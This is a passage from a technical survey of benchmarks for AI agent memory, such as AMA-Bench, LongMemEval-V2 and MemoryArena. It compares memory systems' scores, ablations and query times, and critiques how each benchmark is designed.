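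HippoRAG 2 comes second of six systems with Qwen3-32B on the real logs, but fifth with GPT-5 mini on the synthetic ones, where Mem0 beats it. This contradicts Zhao and colleagues' claim that the order of the systems stays the same when the model changes, although AMA-Agent comes first both times. The design of a memory system clearly makes a large difference, but a ranking obtained with Qwen3-32B may not apply to another model or another set of logs.

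### A baseline that often sees only part of the log

The name "long context" is slightly misleading for the Qwen3-32B baseline, because the model's window has room for fewer than 29,000 tokens of log after Zhao and colleagues reserved about 4,000 for the answer. All the database logs fit, and the longest software-engineering log, at 28,615 tokens, barely fits. The open-ended tool-use logs average ten times the limit, and cutting a log of that length to fit removes about nine-tenths of it, including the middle, where much of the evidence is.

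Oddly, the damage hardly shows in the scores by domain. On the leaderboard, Qwen3-32B scores between 48.6 and 55.1 per cent in all six domains. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose window can hold even the longest log, scores almost the same overall. Perhaps the annotators who worked with logs of 289,000 tokens asked about conspicuous moments, or perhaps those questions are easier for some other reason.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect more directly with Trajectory Memory, which keeps the log unchanged. For each question, it selects the steps that the question names or shares words with, adds neighbouring steps up to 26,000 tokens, and presents them all in their original order. They compared it with the long-context baseline under five models. On logs that exceeded the limit, it scored 8.7 to 15.0 points higher. On logs that fitted, the difference ranged from 2.3 points lower to 5.5 points higher.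 Choosing which steps to show therefore helps most when the log is too long to show in full, as the MemoryAgentBench results also suggest.

The baseline's score also varies between papers. Yang and colleagues got 65.0 per cent from Qwen3-32B reading the logs, 13 points more than Zhao and colleagues and nearly 8 points above AMA-Agent's published score. Both teams used the same questions and judge prompt, so the 13-point difference presumably comes from how they ran the model. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) reports a different score for AMA-Agent as well, 75.3 per cent in a separate rerun. These differences make AMA-Agent's 5.4-point lead over plain reading hard to trust. Mem0's poor result is more reliable, because Mem0 also came last in both later comparisons.

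### Losing a fact and failing to find it

A score alone can't separate what Build lost from what Retrieve missed, but Zhao and colleagues did so with an experiment on BabyAI logs. For each question, the program that generated the log identifies the "needle", the smallest set of steps that contains all the evidence. The same model then answers under three conditions:

1. It receives the original text of the needle steps.
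2. It receives what the memory system stored about those steps. Retrieval can't fail here, so any drop from the original text is a loss in construction.
3. The memory system runs normally on the whole log and has to supply the evidence itself. Any further drop should be a loss in retrieval.

| System | Original steps | Stored version of those steps | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 46 | 37 | 21 |
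| A-Mem | 46 | 29 | 24 |
| MEM1 | 46 | 29 | 20 |
| MemoryBank | 46 | 27 | 26 |

HippoRAG 2 loses 9 points in construction and 16 in retrieval. It keeps the original passages, so the evidence is mostly there, but its search often fails to find it. MemoryBank loses 19 points when it writes its summaries and only one more when it searches them. Better search would therefore help HippoRAG 2 more than better notes would, but it would do little for MemoryBank. The total scores don't show this difference, since the two systems finish only five points apart.

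MemoryBank's one-point loss in retrieval doesn't mean that it searches well, because a system whose notes are already poor has little left to lose in retrieval. MEM1 has no search step, so its second drop can't be a retrieval failure in the ordinary sense. Later rewriting probably removed details, or the rest of the summary distracted the model.

Qwen3-32B answered only 46% of the questions correctly when it was given exactly the right steps, so even with a perfect memory system it would get more than half of them wrong. That loss of 54 points is over twice as large as the loss from any of the four memory systems. Some of it may come from faulty reference answers and much of it from the reasoning required, as BabyAI questions draw on 11 pieces of evidence on average.

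### AMA-Agent's graph and search tools

AMA-Agent addresses both kinds of loss. It builds its store by using a language model to process each action together with the observations before and after it, and to extract the objects involved, their states and what depended on what. The results form a "causality graph" whose nodes are states. Directed links run from causes to effects, and undirected links connect states with objects. Each node also has an embedding.

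For each question, AMA-Agent fetches the five nodes that match it best and prompts the model to judge whether they are enough. If they aren't, the model can search the graph by following links to nearby nodes, or write and run a short Python program over the original log. The instructions require a program for every counting question, because a count over five nodes would be too low. In a sample of 200 questions, AMA-Agent used the graph search for 10 per cent and a program for 23.5 per cent.

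AMA-Agent therefore combines what Chen and colleagues call index-based memory and agentic search. It builds a structure in advance but keeps the raw log for questions it can't answer from the structure.

Zhao and colleagues tested each part by removing it. The score falls from 57 to 43 per cent without the graph, and to 44 without the search tools. They take this as evidence that both parts are necessary, which seems right. But plain dense retrieval scores 42, so each part adds only a point or two alone, while both together add 15. It's hard to see why the parts help so little alone, particularly the program, which ought to help with counting even without a graph.

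It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from causality. The construction prompt printed in the paper includes an instruction to record each important step with exact values, but none to identify causes. The retrieval prompt describes graph search as fetching particular steps or the steps just before and after them. Much of the improvement may come from copying values exactly, retrieving neighbouring steps and using a program to count, none of which requires a graph of causes. Removing only the causal links while keeping the step records would show how much the links contribute, but the paper doesn't include this test.

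### Whether question scores predict success at tasks

Systems tested on AMA-Bench answer questions about a log but never act, so it matters whether good answers go with good task performance. Zhao and colleagues checked this by running the same Qwen3-32B agent with six kinds of memory on tasks in TextWorld and Spider 2.0. They compared the share of tasks it completed with the share of questions it answered correctly about the same environment.

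| Memory | TextWorld tasks | TextWorld questions | Spider 2.0 tasks | Spider 2.0 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA-Agent | 51.5 | 40.4 | 26.2 | 57.4 |
| Long context | 47.5 | 33.0 | 23.5 | 50.9 |
| Dense retrieval | 37.5 | 13.9 | 21.4 | 45.4 |
| MemoryBank | 31.5 | 11.9 | 17.2 | 26.0 |
| Mem0 | 30.0 | 11.8 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| HippoRAG | 27.5 | 11.6 | 23.8 | 50.5 |

The correlation is 0.96 in TextWorld and 0.98 in Spider 2.0. This is useful evidence of a kind that few memory benchmarks offer, but each correlation is calculated from six points. The 95% confidence interval for the TextWorld correlation runs from about 0.67 to almost 1.

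The table also shows that, despite such a correlation, the gap between systems on questions can be much larger or smaller than their gap on tasks. In TextWorld, the four weakest systems are within 2.3 points of each other on questions but ten points apart on tasks. In Spider 2.0, AMA-Agent leads Mem0 by 44.5 points on questions and by 10.6 on tasks. The relationship between the two scores also differs between environments. With HippoRAG, the agent answers 50.5 per cent of the questions and completes 23.8 per cent of the tasks in Spider 2.0, but answers 11.6 per cent and completes 27.5 per cent in TextWorld.

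*Mem2ActBench* (2026) raises a different objection, that an explicit question tells the system what to look for. An agent working on a task has to notice that something it saw earlier is relevant, and then apply it correctly when it calls a tool. The objection applies to AMA-Bench as well as to the chat benchmarks. The six-system comparison partly addresses it, because those agents had to act, but it can't show whether the systems would rank in the same order in web browsing or software engineering, which make up much of AMA-Bench.

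The main reason to ask questions anyway is speed. With the long-context baseline, a TextWorld task took an average of 2,176 seconds and a question took 1.4, so about 1,500 questions take as long as one task. Questions are a sensible first test for comparing many designs quickly, but a small difference in scores still needs to be confirmed on real tasks.

AMA-Bench is also limited to one task at a time. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the store is built from a single trajectory, so it contains nothing from earlier tasks. An agent that has used the same website for fifty tasks might have learned which menu contains a setting, but AMA-Bench can't test for that knowledge. LongMemEval-V2 tests this kind of knowledge, gathered over many trajectories.

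### AgentLongBench, EMemBench and Memoria-Bench

Three other benchmarks test models with questions about agents' logs, and each changes a different part of the design. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the logs to 4 million tokens. The logs come from a guessing game where a player tries to identify a hidden Pokémon. In each round, the player calls a search tool, gets a list of candidates, makes a guess and learns how each attribute of the guess compares with the target. A rule-based program produces the rounds, so the tested model only reads the log, as in AMA-Bench.

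The simulation allows a comparison that real logs don't. In the "concise" version, the tool returns only the candidates that meet all the conditions, and a log of a given length contains hundreds of short rounds. In the "verbose" version, the tool returns a full list for each condition, so the log has fewer but much longer rounds. For every question, Fang and colleagues calculated how many tokens a model has to go through to collect the evidence. These are GPT-4.1's results with 128K tokens of log:

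| Version | Question about | Tokens needed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | game's replies | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | game's replies | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | tool output | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | tool output | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the amount of necessary text rises, even though the total length is the same in every row. Four rows are too few to prove that this amount causes the drop, especially since the questions also differ, but it explains the results far better than total length does. The pattern also fits what Yang and colleagues found about counting.

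Another version replaces every name with a code such as "Item_84", so that knowledge of Pokémon is no help. When asked to work out the hidden item from all the clues, GPT-4.1 was right about 30 to 40 per cent of the time at shorter lengths with the real names, but nearly all models fell to almost zero with the codes. Fang and colleagues also tested a Qwen3 model with four memory systems (RAG, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS), and the model did better without them at most lengths. MemoryOS was slightly ahead at 32K tokens but fell behind at longer lengths. These results are plausible because every clue in this game matters, and a system that loses one can no longer identify the hidden item.

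Unlike AMA-Bench, *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) questions each agent about a game it has played itself. The games are 15 text adventures and Crafter, a survival game with images. A program generates about 80 questions per run, such as how many wooden swords the player had at step 120, and computes the correct answers from the game's internal records. The agent must answer from the memory it formed while playing.

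In the text games, A-Mem raised Qwen3-32B's score from 44.9 to 51.9 per cent, but GPT-5.1's only from 49.7 to 49.9 per cent. Li, Zhu and colleagues also tested the GPT-5.1 systems on fixed logs of games that GPT-4.1 had played. Relative to plain reading, the memory systems, particularly A-Mem and LangMem, did better on games they played themselves than on the fixed logs. If this holds generally, benchmarks with finished logs, such as AMA-Bench, understate what memory systems contribute to an agent that builds its memory as it works.

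A less flattering explanation is that agents that play differently get different questions, and shorter games produce easier ones. Mem0 averaged 44 per cent on runs that ended early and 29 per cent on runs that reached the 200-step limit. Li, Zhu and colleagues offer a setting that restricts the questions to the first part of every game, which would make the comparison fairer, but their main results don't use it.

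In AMA-Bench's human study, eleven people played the text games and answered 23 per cent of the questions correctly from memory. With the log in front of them and a minute per question, they answered 66 per cent correctly. People are not good at remembering exact counts from step 120, so 66 per cent is the more useful target for a memory system.

*Memoria-Bench* uses complete logs of agents doing research, coding and scientific work, some millions of tokens long. Its long logs cover several kinds of work, whereas AMA-Bench's come almost entirely from one domain. Memoria-Bench's questions require combining events over time, linking several pieces of evidence or tracking a state over a long stretch, and they are designed so that a summary of the log isn't enough to answer them. Long-context models and memory systems both did substantially worse on the long, noisy logs.

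## LongMemEval-V2: questions about hundreds of past tasks in one environment

Whereas AMA-Bench covers one task at a time, LongMemEval-V2 tests what a system has learned about a few websites from hundreds of tasks on them. Wu et al. based it on what an experienced colleague knows and a newcomer doesn't, such as which fields a form requires, what a button does, how to do a routine job and what tends to go wrong. The questions typically describe a page or a situation rather than a past task, because a colleague can know all this without remembering when they learned it.

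| Ability | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Static state | Which fields are mandatory on the forum's form for a new submission? | Title and Forum |
| Dynamic state | On the shopping site, which two links appear after you narrow a category by price? | "Remove This Item" and "Clear All" |
| Workflows | Your order history shows items 1 to 10 of 37. Which page link leads most directly to the oldest orders? | 4 |
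| Pitfalls ("gotchas") | A new worker sends a screenshot of an empty list and asks where the records went. | A filter from an earlier search is still on |
| False premises | Where is the Resolve button on the form for creating a change request? | That form has no such button |

The pitfall and false-premise examples are illustrations, not actual questions, although the Resolve button really is missing from that form. "Dynamic state" means what an action does to a page, not facts that change over the months, as they do in Memora. Wu and colleagues shuffle the order of the past tasks, so no question can depend on which visit to a site came last.

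The published percentages fit a split of the 451 questions into 189 static, 127 dynamic, 106 workflow and 29 pitfall questions. These four groups account for all 451, so the false-premise questions must be inside the first three, which makes sense because Wu and colleagues wrote them by altering ordinary questions. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts 295 questions that a program can mark. An LLM judge marks the other 156, which consist of the 29 pitfall questions and the false-premise questions, so there are probably 127 false-premise questions. The main results give no separate score for them, and a single pitfall question changes its category's score by more than three percentage points.

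LongMemEval-V2 always marks an answer of "UNKNOWN" wrong, and on a false-premise question the system has to point out the mistake. This is a clear improvement on the original LongMemEval's abstention questions, which a system with no memory can pass by refusing to answer. One loophole is that the judge also accepts a statement that the system has no access to the user's site and so can't check.

### Past tasks on four websites

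The logs come from sandboxed copies of an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum similar to Reddit, and ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for things like IT requests and equipment orders. The first three belong to WebArena, a set of test websites for agents, and the ServiceNow tasks come from WorkArena and its extension WorkArena++. Wu and colleagues left out WebArena's versions of Wikipedia, GitLab and a map site because these had fewer local customisations for an agent to learn.

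Agents produced 1,540 trajectories on these sites, 73 per cent of them using GPT-5 mini. A trajectory averages 28 states, each of which includes a screenshot and an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's buttons, fields and links. The agents succeeded in 52 per cent of the runs. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept the failures and report that many questions can be answered only from a failed run. This is plausible, since an agent that takes a wrong turn sees pages and error messages that a successful agent doesn't. A memory system that stores only successful methods would lose this evidence.

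The original task descriptions for ServiceNow sometimes contained step-by-step directions. For example, one task was to find the warranty date of an employee's laptop, and its description also named the menu and filter to use. Wu and colleagues removed such directions so that a system could not answer a workflow question just by reading the task description.

One graduate student and three undergraduates wrote the questions, and at least one other annotator checked each of them. Leading models had good knowledge of the public versions of this software, so the team discarded or rewrote questions until at least two of four models failed. Some of the models' wrong answers became options in multiple-choice questions.

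The team then had to find every trajectory that contained the answer to each question. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed candidates, and people checked the ones that went into the final histories. For the small tier, a program chose a small set of trajectories that together covered all the questions, 44 for the WebArena sites and 49 for ServiceNow, and added others to make two histories of 100 trajectories each. Nearly half of each history is evidence for some question, but only a little of it is relevant to any particular one. In the medium tier, every question has its own history of about 500 trajectories. The trajectories added to lengthen each history don't contain the answer, so the medium tier may also have fewer copies of the evidence.

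Wu and colleagues give the lengths as 25 million and 115 million tokens. The filler resembles the evidence more than in the original LongMemEval because it shows the same sites and often the same pages, so the right passage is harder to find.

### Insert, Query and a fixed reader

A memory system has to provide two functions. Insert takes one trajectory and updates the store, and Query takes a question and returns text and images. These correspond to Build and Retrieve, except that the store grows one trajectory at a time:

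```
M_j = Insert(M_(j−1), h_j)          for each trajectory h_1 … h_m
c = Query(M_m, q)
answer = Reader(q, first 200,000 tokens of c)
```

Every system uses the same reader, a fairly small open model called Qwen3.5-9B, so one system can't beat another simply by using a stronger model to write the final answer. Wu and colleagues adjusted the prompt until the reader scored close to zero with no context and as high as possible with the right context.

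A system can return at most 200,000 tokens, so it has to select which parts of the history to return. Yang and colleagues count about 104,000 tokens in the median trajectory of the small tier, so a system could return only one or two whole trajectories out of 100. The long-context baseline can't be run either, because 25 million tokens is far beyond the context window of any model in the study.

### Scores without a history, and with the right one

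Before testing memory systems, Wu and colleagues checked that answering the questions required the history and that the labelled trajectories were enough to answer them. They left the false-premise questions out of both checks.

Without any history, Kimi-K2.5 scored highest of seven large models, at 14.1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11.8 and GPT-5.2 scored 4.7. The scores are low partly because the team had removed questions that models could answer and instructed the models not to guess. They still confirm that a memory system can't do well here on general knowledge alone.

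Supplying the right evidence raised scores a great deal:

| What the model receives | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Every trajectory that contains the answer, in full | 59.6 | 65.3 |
| Only the relevant states and their neighbours, with notes | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| The same trajectories as files, searched with Codex | | 89.7 |

Performance therefore depends on more than picking the right trajectories. Cutting them down to the relevant moments and adding notes raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by another 23 points, partly because the full trajectories could overflow its context window. GPT-5.4-mini did best when it could open and explore the files, although that run also used a higher reasoning setting.

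The pitfall questions remained difficult throughout. Even when Codex had the right files, it answered only 15 of the 29 correctly (52 per cent). Answering them requires matching a newcomer's screenshot to something that went wrong in an earlier run, and the evidence can be subtle.

### Results and query times

These are the main results, with the average time that each system took to return its context:

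| System | Small tier | Medium tier | Average | Seconds per query (small / medium) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| RAG over states | 42.8 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| RAG over states and notes | 51.0 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 0.2 / 0.3 |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6 | 57.0 | 57.8 | 26.9 / 25.8 |
| Codex over files | 69.9 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 177.2 / 185.8 |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9 | 70.1 | 72.5 | 108.3 / 139.9 |

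The two AgentRunbook systems are Wu and colleagues' own designs. AgentRunbook-R is mainly an index-based memory, and AgentRunbook-C is a form of agentic search.

Making the history about five times as long lowered the scores of Codex and AgentRunbook-R by less than two points each. AgentRunbook-C's score fell by almost five, and its lead over plain Codex shrank from about 23 questions to about 6. Only the lead on the small tier is statistically significant. Most of that lead came from workflow questions, on which AgentRunbook-C scored 72.6 per cent and Codex scored 57.5. On the medium tier, both scored 61.3 on workflows. AgentRunbook-C's clearest advantage over Codex is that it is faster on both tiers.

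Wu and colleagues didn't run Mem0, A-Mem, HippoRAG 2 or other established memory systems. They argue that most of these are designed for conversations and would do poorly on web logs without a lot of adaptation. That is probably right, given the AMA-Bench results, but leaving these systems out means the team compares its own designs only with fairly simple baselines.

### AgentRunbook-R: three stores and a query writer

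AgentRunbook-R processes each trajectory as it arrives and fills three stores. The first holds every state with its neighbours, including the screenshot and page text. The second holds events, which a language model writes by comparing the page before and after each action and describing what changed. The third holds two notes per trajectory, one on how to do the task and one with hints, such as that a feature is missing or that two controls are easy to confuse.

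When a question arrives, Qwen3.5-9B writes search queries for each store: up to five for states, one for events and one for notes. In one ServiceNow question, the system must name the button that appears on the form for a new incident but not on the form for a change request. The model wrote a separate query for each form, and the search returned both pages, which show that the extra button is Resolve. A single search using the question's wording might easily have returned two views of the same form.

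Removing one store at a time gives an idea of what each contributes:

| Version | Small tier | Medium tier |
|---|---|---|
| Full AgentRunbook-R | 58.6 | 57.0 |
| Without states | 42.3 | 33.5 |
| Without events | 55.6 | 48.4 |
| Without notes | 57.9 | 49.9 |

The original states matter most. Without them, accuracy on static questions in the small tier falls from 66.1 to 28.6 per cent, presumably because a model writing notes can't record every field and button on a page. The events and notes add little on the small tier but seven to nine points each on the medium tier, perhaps because a written description of what happened offers another way to find the right page among five times as many similar ones.

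The version without events is also similar in design to RAG over states and notes, except that a model writes its queries. It scores 4.6 points higher than that baseline on the small tier and 2.5 points higher on the medium tier, which roughly measures how much the query writing adds.

### AgentRunbook-C: files and instructions

AgentRunbook-C does almost nothing when a trajectory arrives except save it to disk. For each question, it starts Codex in a folder that contains the question, all the trajectories and three aids:

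- an instruction document, which tells Codex to work out what kind of question it has, shortlist a few trajectories and check them for exact evidence
- two summaries of the whole collection, one short and one fuller
- a script that prints a chosen state, a range of states or the matches for a word in one trajectory

Codex then writes a short note and selects up to 20 states, which go to the reader.

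The aids change how Codex searches. On the medium tier, plain Codex ran an average of 21.8 commands per question to search or read the raw files. AgentRunbook-C ran an average of 1.2 such commands and 18.0 that used the summaries or the script.

| Version | Small tier | Medium tier | Seconds per query (small / medium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AgentRunbook-C | 74.9 | 70.1 | 108 / 140 |
| Without instructions | 70.1 | 64.1 | 168 / 232 |
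| Without summaries | 74.7 | 68.1 | 155 / 212 |
| Without the script | 71.4 | 71.8 | 146 / 183 |

The instructions are the most valuable of the three. Without them, the system is slower and scores about five or six points lower, and on the medium tier it does worse than plain Codex. The summaries mostly save time. The script saves time too, but its effect on accuracy is unclear. The version without it has the best medium-tier score, but its lead of about eight questions over the full version could easily be chance.

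### A stronger model and a note that can contain the answer

AgentRunbook-C beats AgentRunbook-R by nearly 15 points on average, but the two systems use different models, so the gap can't be attributed to searching files instead of building an index alone. AgentRunbook-R uses Qwen3.5-9B to write its events, notes and queries, while the coding agents use GPT-5.4-mini at its highest reasoning setting. When the two models read the same evidence in the pilot study, GPT-5.4-mini scored four to six points higher, and it may have a larger advantage at planning a search. Running AgentRunbook-R with GPT-5.4-mini would separate the effect of the model from that of the method, but Wu and colleagues don't report such a run.

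The fixed reader doesn't remove this advantage, because the search model can solve the question and put the solution in its note. In the published example about the forum's submission form, AgentRunbook-C's note states that Title and Forum are required, which is the complete answer, so Qwen3.5-9B only has to copy it. Codex also has instructions to point out if the evidence contradicts the question, and Wu and colleagues credit this for its better results on questions with false premises. AgentRunbook-R passes on the evidence without comment and does no better than simple RAG on those questions.

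Whether it is unfair for a memory system to return the answer depends on what the score is for. Such a system would be useful to an agent at work, but its score measures storage, search and reasoning together, so it is a less direct measure of the quality of the store.

The query times have the opposite bias because they leave out the work done at Insert, where AgentRunbook-R needs a model call for every change of state. At 28 states per trajectory, that is roughly 2,700 calls for a history of 100 trajectories and 13,500 for one of 500. AgentRunbook-C makes none of these calls. An index can still take less computation overall if agents query the same history often enough, but the published times can't show how many queries that would require.

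### Accuracy against time

A two-minute wait may be acceptable for a single question before a task starts. But on the small tier, an agent that consulted AgentRunbook-C at each of 28 steps would wait about 50 minutes in total, compared with about 13 minutes for AgentRunbook-R.

Wu and colleagues take account of this in the scoring of their leaderboard, which had no entries in mid-May 2026. For a set of systems *F*, they define *A*(*T*) as the best accuracy that any of them reaches within *T* seconds, and average it over time limits from 1 to 200 seconds:

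```
LAFS(F) = 1 / ln(200/1) × ∫ A(T) dT/T      from T = 1 to T = 200
score of S = LAFS(F with S added) − LAFS(F)
```

*F* initially contains the two AgentRunbook systems, plain Codex, and RAG over states and notes. A new system scores zero unless it beats the best of these at at least one time limit.

Dividing by *T* strongly favours fast systems, because the stretch from 1 to 14 seconds counts as much as the stretch from 14 to 200. If the small-tier results in the main table are the starting set, a new system with 60 per cent accuracy that answers in one second would score about 6.0 points, while one with 85 per cent accuracy that answers in 100 seconds would score about 1.6. The most accurate system may therefore rank low on this leaderboard, and anyone whose agents can wait for answers should look at the accuracy figures separately.

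### Raw pages and notes in a later study

In November 2026, Yang, Yan and colleagues used the small tier to measure how much a single memory helps with a single question. They divided the trajectories into 1,889 page visits. The model gpt-oss-120b answered each question with and without a particular visit in its prompt, alongside the same four unrelated visits as filler. Adding a visit that contained the answer raised accuracy from 11.5 to 46.0 per cent, while adding other visits made little difference.

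They then rewrote the visits as summaries or structured notes, without showing the writer any questions. The table shows the percentage-point gain from adding each version, for visits whose original text contained the answer. They added filler to keep the total prompt length the same.

| Form of the memory | Average tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original page text | 9,228 | 35 |
| Summary | 323 | 4 |
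| Structured note | 238 | 1 |

Most summaries had lost the answer. The minority that kept it gained 25 points, so the short format wasn't the main problem. The structured notes had another disadvantage, because their template was for lessons about procedures while the questions were about specific facts. A writer instructed to preserve names and values might do much better. Still, the result agrees with the AgentRunbook-R ablation, where removing the original states reduced performance the most.

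Finding the right visit was also hard. Embedding search placed 40 per cent of the visits that contained the answer in its top ten, and BM25 word matching placed 21 per cent. These figures come from only 75 questions with distinctive answers that a program can mark, so they don't cover pitfalls or false premises. They also aren't comparable with the accuracy scores of Wu and colleagues, who used a different reader and let systems return far more material.

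### How much experience the questions require

Most questions in LongMemEval-V2 need evidence from only a single trajectory, even though the history is very large. The average is 1.4 trajectories, and no question needs more than five. Yang and colleagues found a similar concentration when counting how many questions each page visit helped answer. Of the 165 page visits that contained the answer to at least one of their 75 questions, 119 were useful for exactly one.

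This weakens the comparison with an experienced colleague. People learn some things at work through repetition, such as which of two methods usually fails or which error they can safely ignore. But a system can answer most of these questions after a single visit to the right page, if it can find that visit among hundreds of similar ones. The benchmark therefore tests search through an agent's past work more rigorously than it tests whether a system can draw general lessons from many examples. Workflow and dynamic questions often require combining many states within one trajectory, so answering them takes more than copying a line of text.

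The questions also cover only four web systems, and the records in them are synthetic. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that agents that write code or use computers in other ways may need different memories. Yang and colleagues found some support for this when they applied their method to two coding benchmarks, where even the original memories had no measurable effect.

As in AMA-Bench, the tested system never acts, so correctly naming the mandatory fields on a form doesn't show that it would fill them in before pressing Submit.

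## MemoryArena: tasks in which later steps depend on earlier sessions

MemoryArena requires the tested system to act on what it remembers. The system buys products, plans trips, searches the web and works through proofs in separate sessions, and later sessions depend on information from earlier ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*. Their main finding is that memory systems with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo rarely complete these tasks. The low scores are real, but it is much less clear how much of the failure comes from memory.

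### Acting, storing and acting again

Each task consists of subtasks *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, each with its own session. When a session ends, its record disappears from the agent's prompt, so in the next session the agent can use only what the memory system *M* kept from earlier ones.

```
m   = Retrieve(M, s_i, session so far)
a_t = Agent(s_i, session so far, m)
o_t = Environment(a_t)
M   = Update(M, record of session i)      once session i has ended
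```

The memory store starts empty for every task. The design allows retrieval before every action, but to save money, MemoryArena retrieves only once, at the start of each session. For the long-context baseline, Update appends the record to the store and Retrieve returns the whole store.

In AMA-Bench and LongMemEval-V2, every system reads the same finished logs, so a bad note can only lead to a wrong answer. In MemoryArena, a bad note can lead to a bad action, which then becomes part of the history in memory. Two systems given the same task may therefore have quite different histories by the third session. The agent's actions still affect later sessions less than they would in real work, because the list of subtasks never changes. For example, the agent gets the same instruction in session 4 whatever it bought in session 3.

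### A television and its stand

The shopping tasks use WebShop, an existing simulated online shop. Each task has six purchases and a total budget. For every purchase, the prompt lists five products: the correct one, two others that are compatible with the earlier purchases and two that aren't. It also gives rules about which products are compatible, and a preference for the highest rating, the highest price or the lowest price.

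One of the paper's compatibility rules accepts a 70-inch stand for a 75-inch television and rejects a 50-inch stand. Suppose the agent buys a 75-inch television in session 1. In session 2, it has to buy the highest-rated stand that fits, from these invented options:

| Stand | Length | Rating | Fits the television |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 inches | 4.9 | no |
| B | 48 inches | 4.2 | no |
| C | 70 inches | 4.3 | yes |
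| D | 72 inches | 4.7 | yes |
| E | 70 inches | 4.1 | yes |

The correct choice is D. The instruction for session 2 doesn't repeat the size of the television, so the agent has to get it from memory. If its notes show only that it bought a television, it will probably choose A, which has the best rating. If it remembers the size but stops at the first stand that fits, it will choose C. Four more purchases follow, and each may depend on the television, the stand or something bought since.

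In a real run, the same problem arose later in a chain of purchases. The agent had bought a television and then a compact soundbar, and now needed a wall mount. The rules said that a compact soundbar goes with an articulating mount, not a low-profile one. With the whole history in its prompt, GPT-5-mini bought an articulating mount. When BM25 word matching was used instead, the search returned the compatibility rules but not the soundbar purchase, and the agent bought a low-profile mount.

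The MemoryArena dataset lists one correct product for each purchase, so an agent that mistakenly bought a 55-inch television, then remembered its size and chose a stand to fit it, would presumably lose marks for both purchases.

### Travel, search and proofs

| Domain | Tasks | Subtasks per task | Average trace, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled shopping | 150 | 6 | 41,500 |
| Group travel planning | 270 | 5–9 | 40,600 |
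| Progressive web search | 256 | 2–16 | 122,400 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 2–16 | 18,100 |
| Physics | 20 | 2–12 | 14,100 |

A task takes 57 action steps on average. The paper gives a total of 766 tasks, but these counts add up to 736, and the public dataset has only 221 search tasks. With 221 search tasks, the subtasks add up to almost exactly the 4,850 that He and colleagues report, so 221 is probably correct.

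**Group travel planning** starts with one traveller's finished itinerary. Five to eight more people then join one at a time, and the agent plans each person's trip in a separate session. A new traveller may ask to share a meal with someone who joined earlier, or may ask for something that compares in a certain way with another traveller's choice. In one task, Jasmine wants breakfast on day 2 at a place that costs within 10 per cent of Rebecca's lunch on day 3 and has a higher rating. Rebecca's lunch cost $48 and the restaurant was rated 2.9, so Jasmine's breakfast has to cost between $43.20 and $52.80 at a place rated above 2.9. These references can form chains up to four links deep.

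**Progressive web search** splits a hard research question into conditions and adds one per session. MemoryArena started with 830 questions from an existing benchmark and removed those that an agent with search tools could answer in one go. Human annotators checked the splits.

In the **formal reasoning** tasks, the agent must give, in order, the intermediate results that lead to the central claim of a research paper in mathematics or physics. In one learning-theory task, the lower bound required by the fourth question relies on the answer to the second. Experts with PhD-level training spent eight to ten hours on each task. An agent that has forgotten an earlier result can sometimes derive it again, so these tasks test memory less directly than the shopping tasks.

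### Three scores

*Success rate* (SR) is the share of tasks that an agent completes, but what counts as completion depends on the domain. In shopping, the whole bundle has to be right, and in travel, every traveller's plan does. In web search and formal reasoning, only the last answer counts.

*Progress score* (PS) is the share of subtasks that the agent gets right, averaged over tasks. If the agent makes five of six purchases correctly in a task, its PS for that task is 0.83 and its SR is 0.

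*Soft progress score* (sPS) gives partial credit within a subtask. He and colleagues use it for travel, where each new traveller has about eight linked constraints and a completely correct plan is rare. For a task with subtasks *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, it is the average share of constraints satisfied:

```
sPS = (1/n) × Σ (constraints satisfied in s_j / constraints in s_j)
```

A plan that satisfies six of eight constraints adds nothing to PS but counts as 0.75 towards sPS.

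### Results by domain

In the table below, GPT-5-mini (which the paper sometimes calls GPT-5.1-mini) is the agent in every row except those for Gemini and Claude. GraphRAG retrieves from a graph that a language model builds from the text, and ReasoningBank stores general lessons from past attempts. All figures are percentages.

| System | Shopping SR | Shopping PS | Travel sPS | Search SR | Mathematics SR | Physics SR |
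|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole history in the prompt:* | | | | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | 1 | 58 | 52 | 6 | 21 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 76 | 62 | 7 | 17 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 79 | 44 | 2 | 20 | 45 |
| *RAG:* | | | | | | |
| BM25 | 0 | 56 | 45 | 28 | 18 | 40 |
| Embeddings | 0 | 55 | 50 | 23 | 25 | 50 |
| GraphRAG | 0 | 52 | 51 | 4 | 23 | 60 |
| *Memory systems:* | | | | | | |
| Letta | 0 | 50 | 35 | 16 | 11 | 45 |
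| Mem0 | 0 | 45 | 24 | 24 | 18 | 25 |
| MIRIX | 0 | 41 | 36 | 10 | 18 | 35 |
| ReasoningBank | 0 | 27 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 35 |

The table leaves out the success rate for travel because it is zero for every system.

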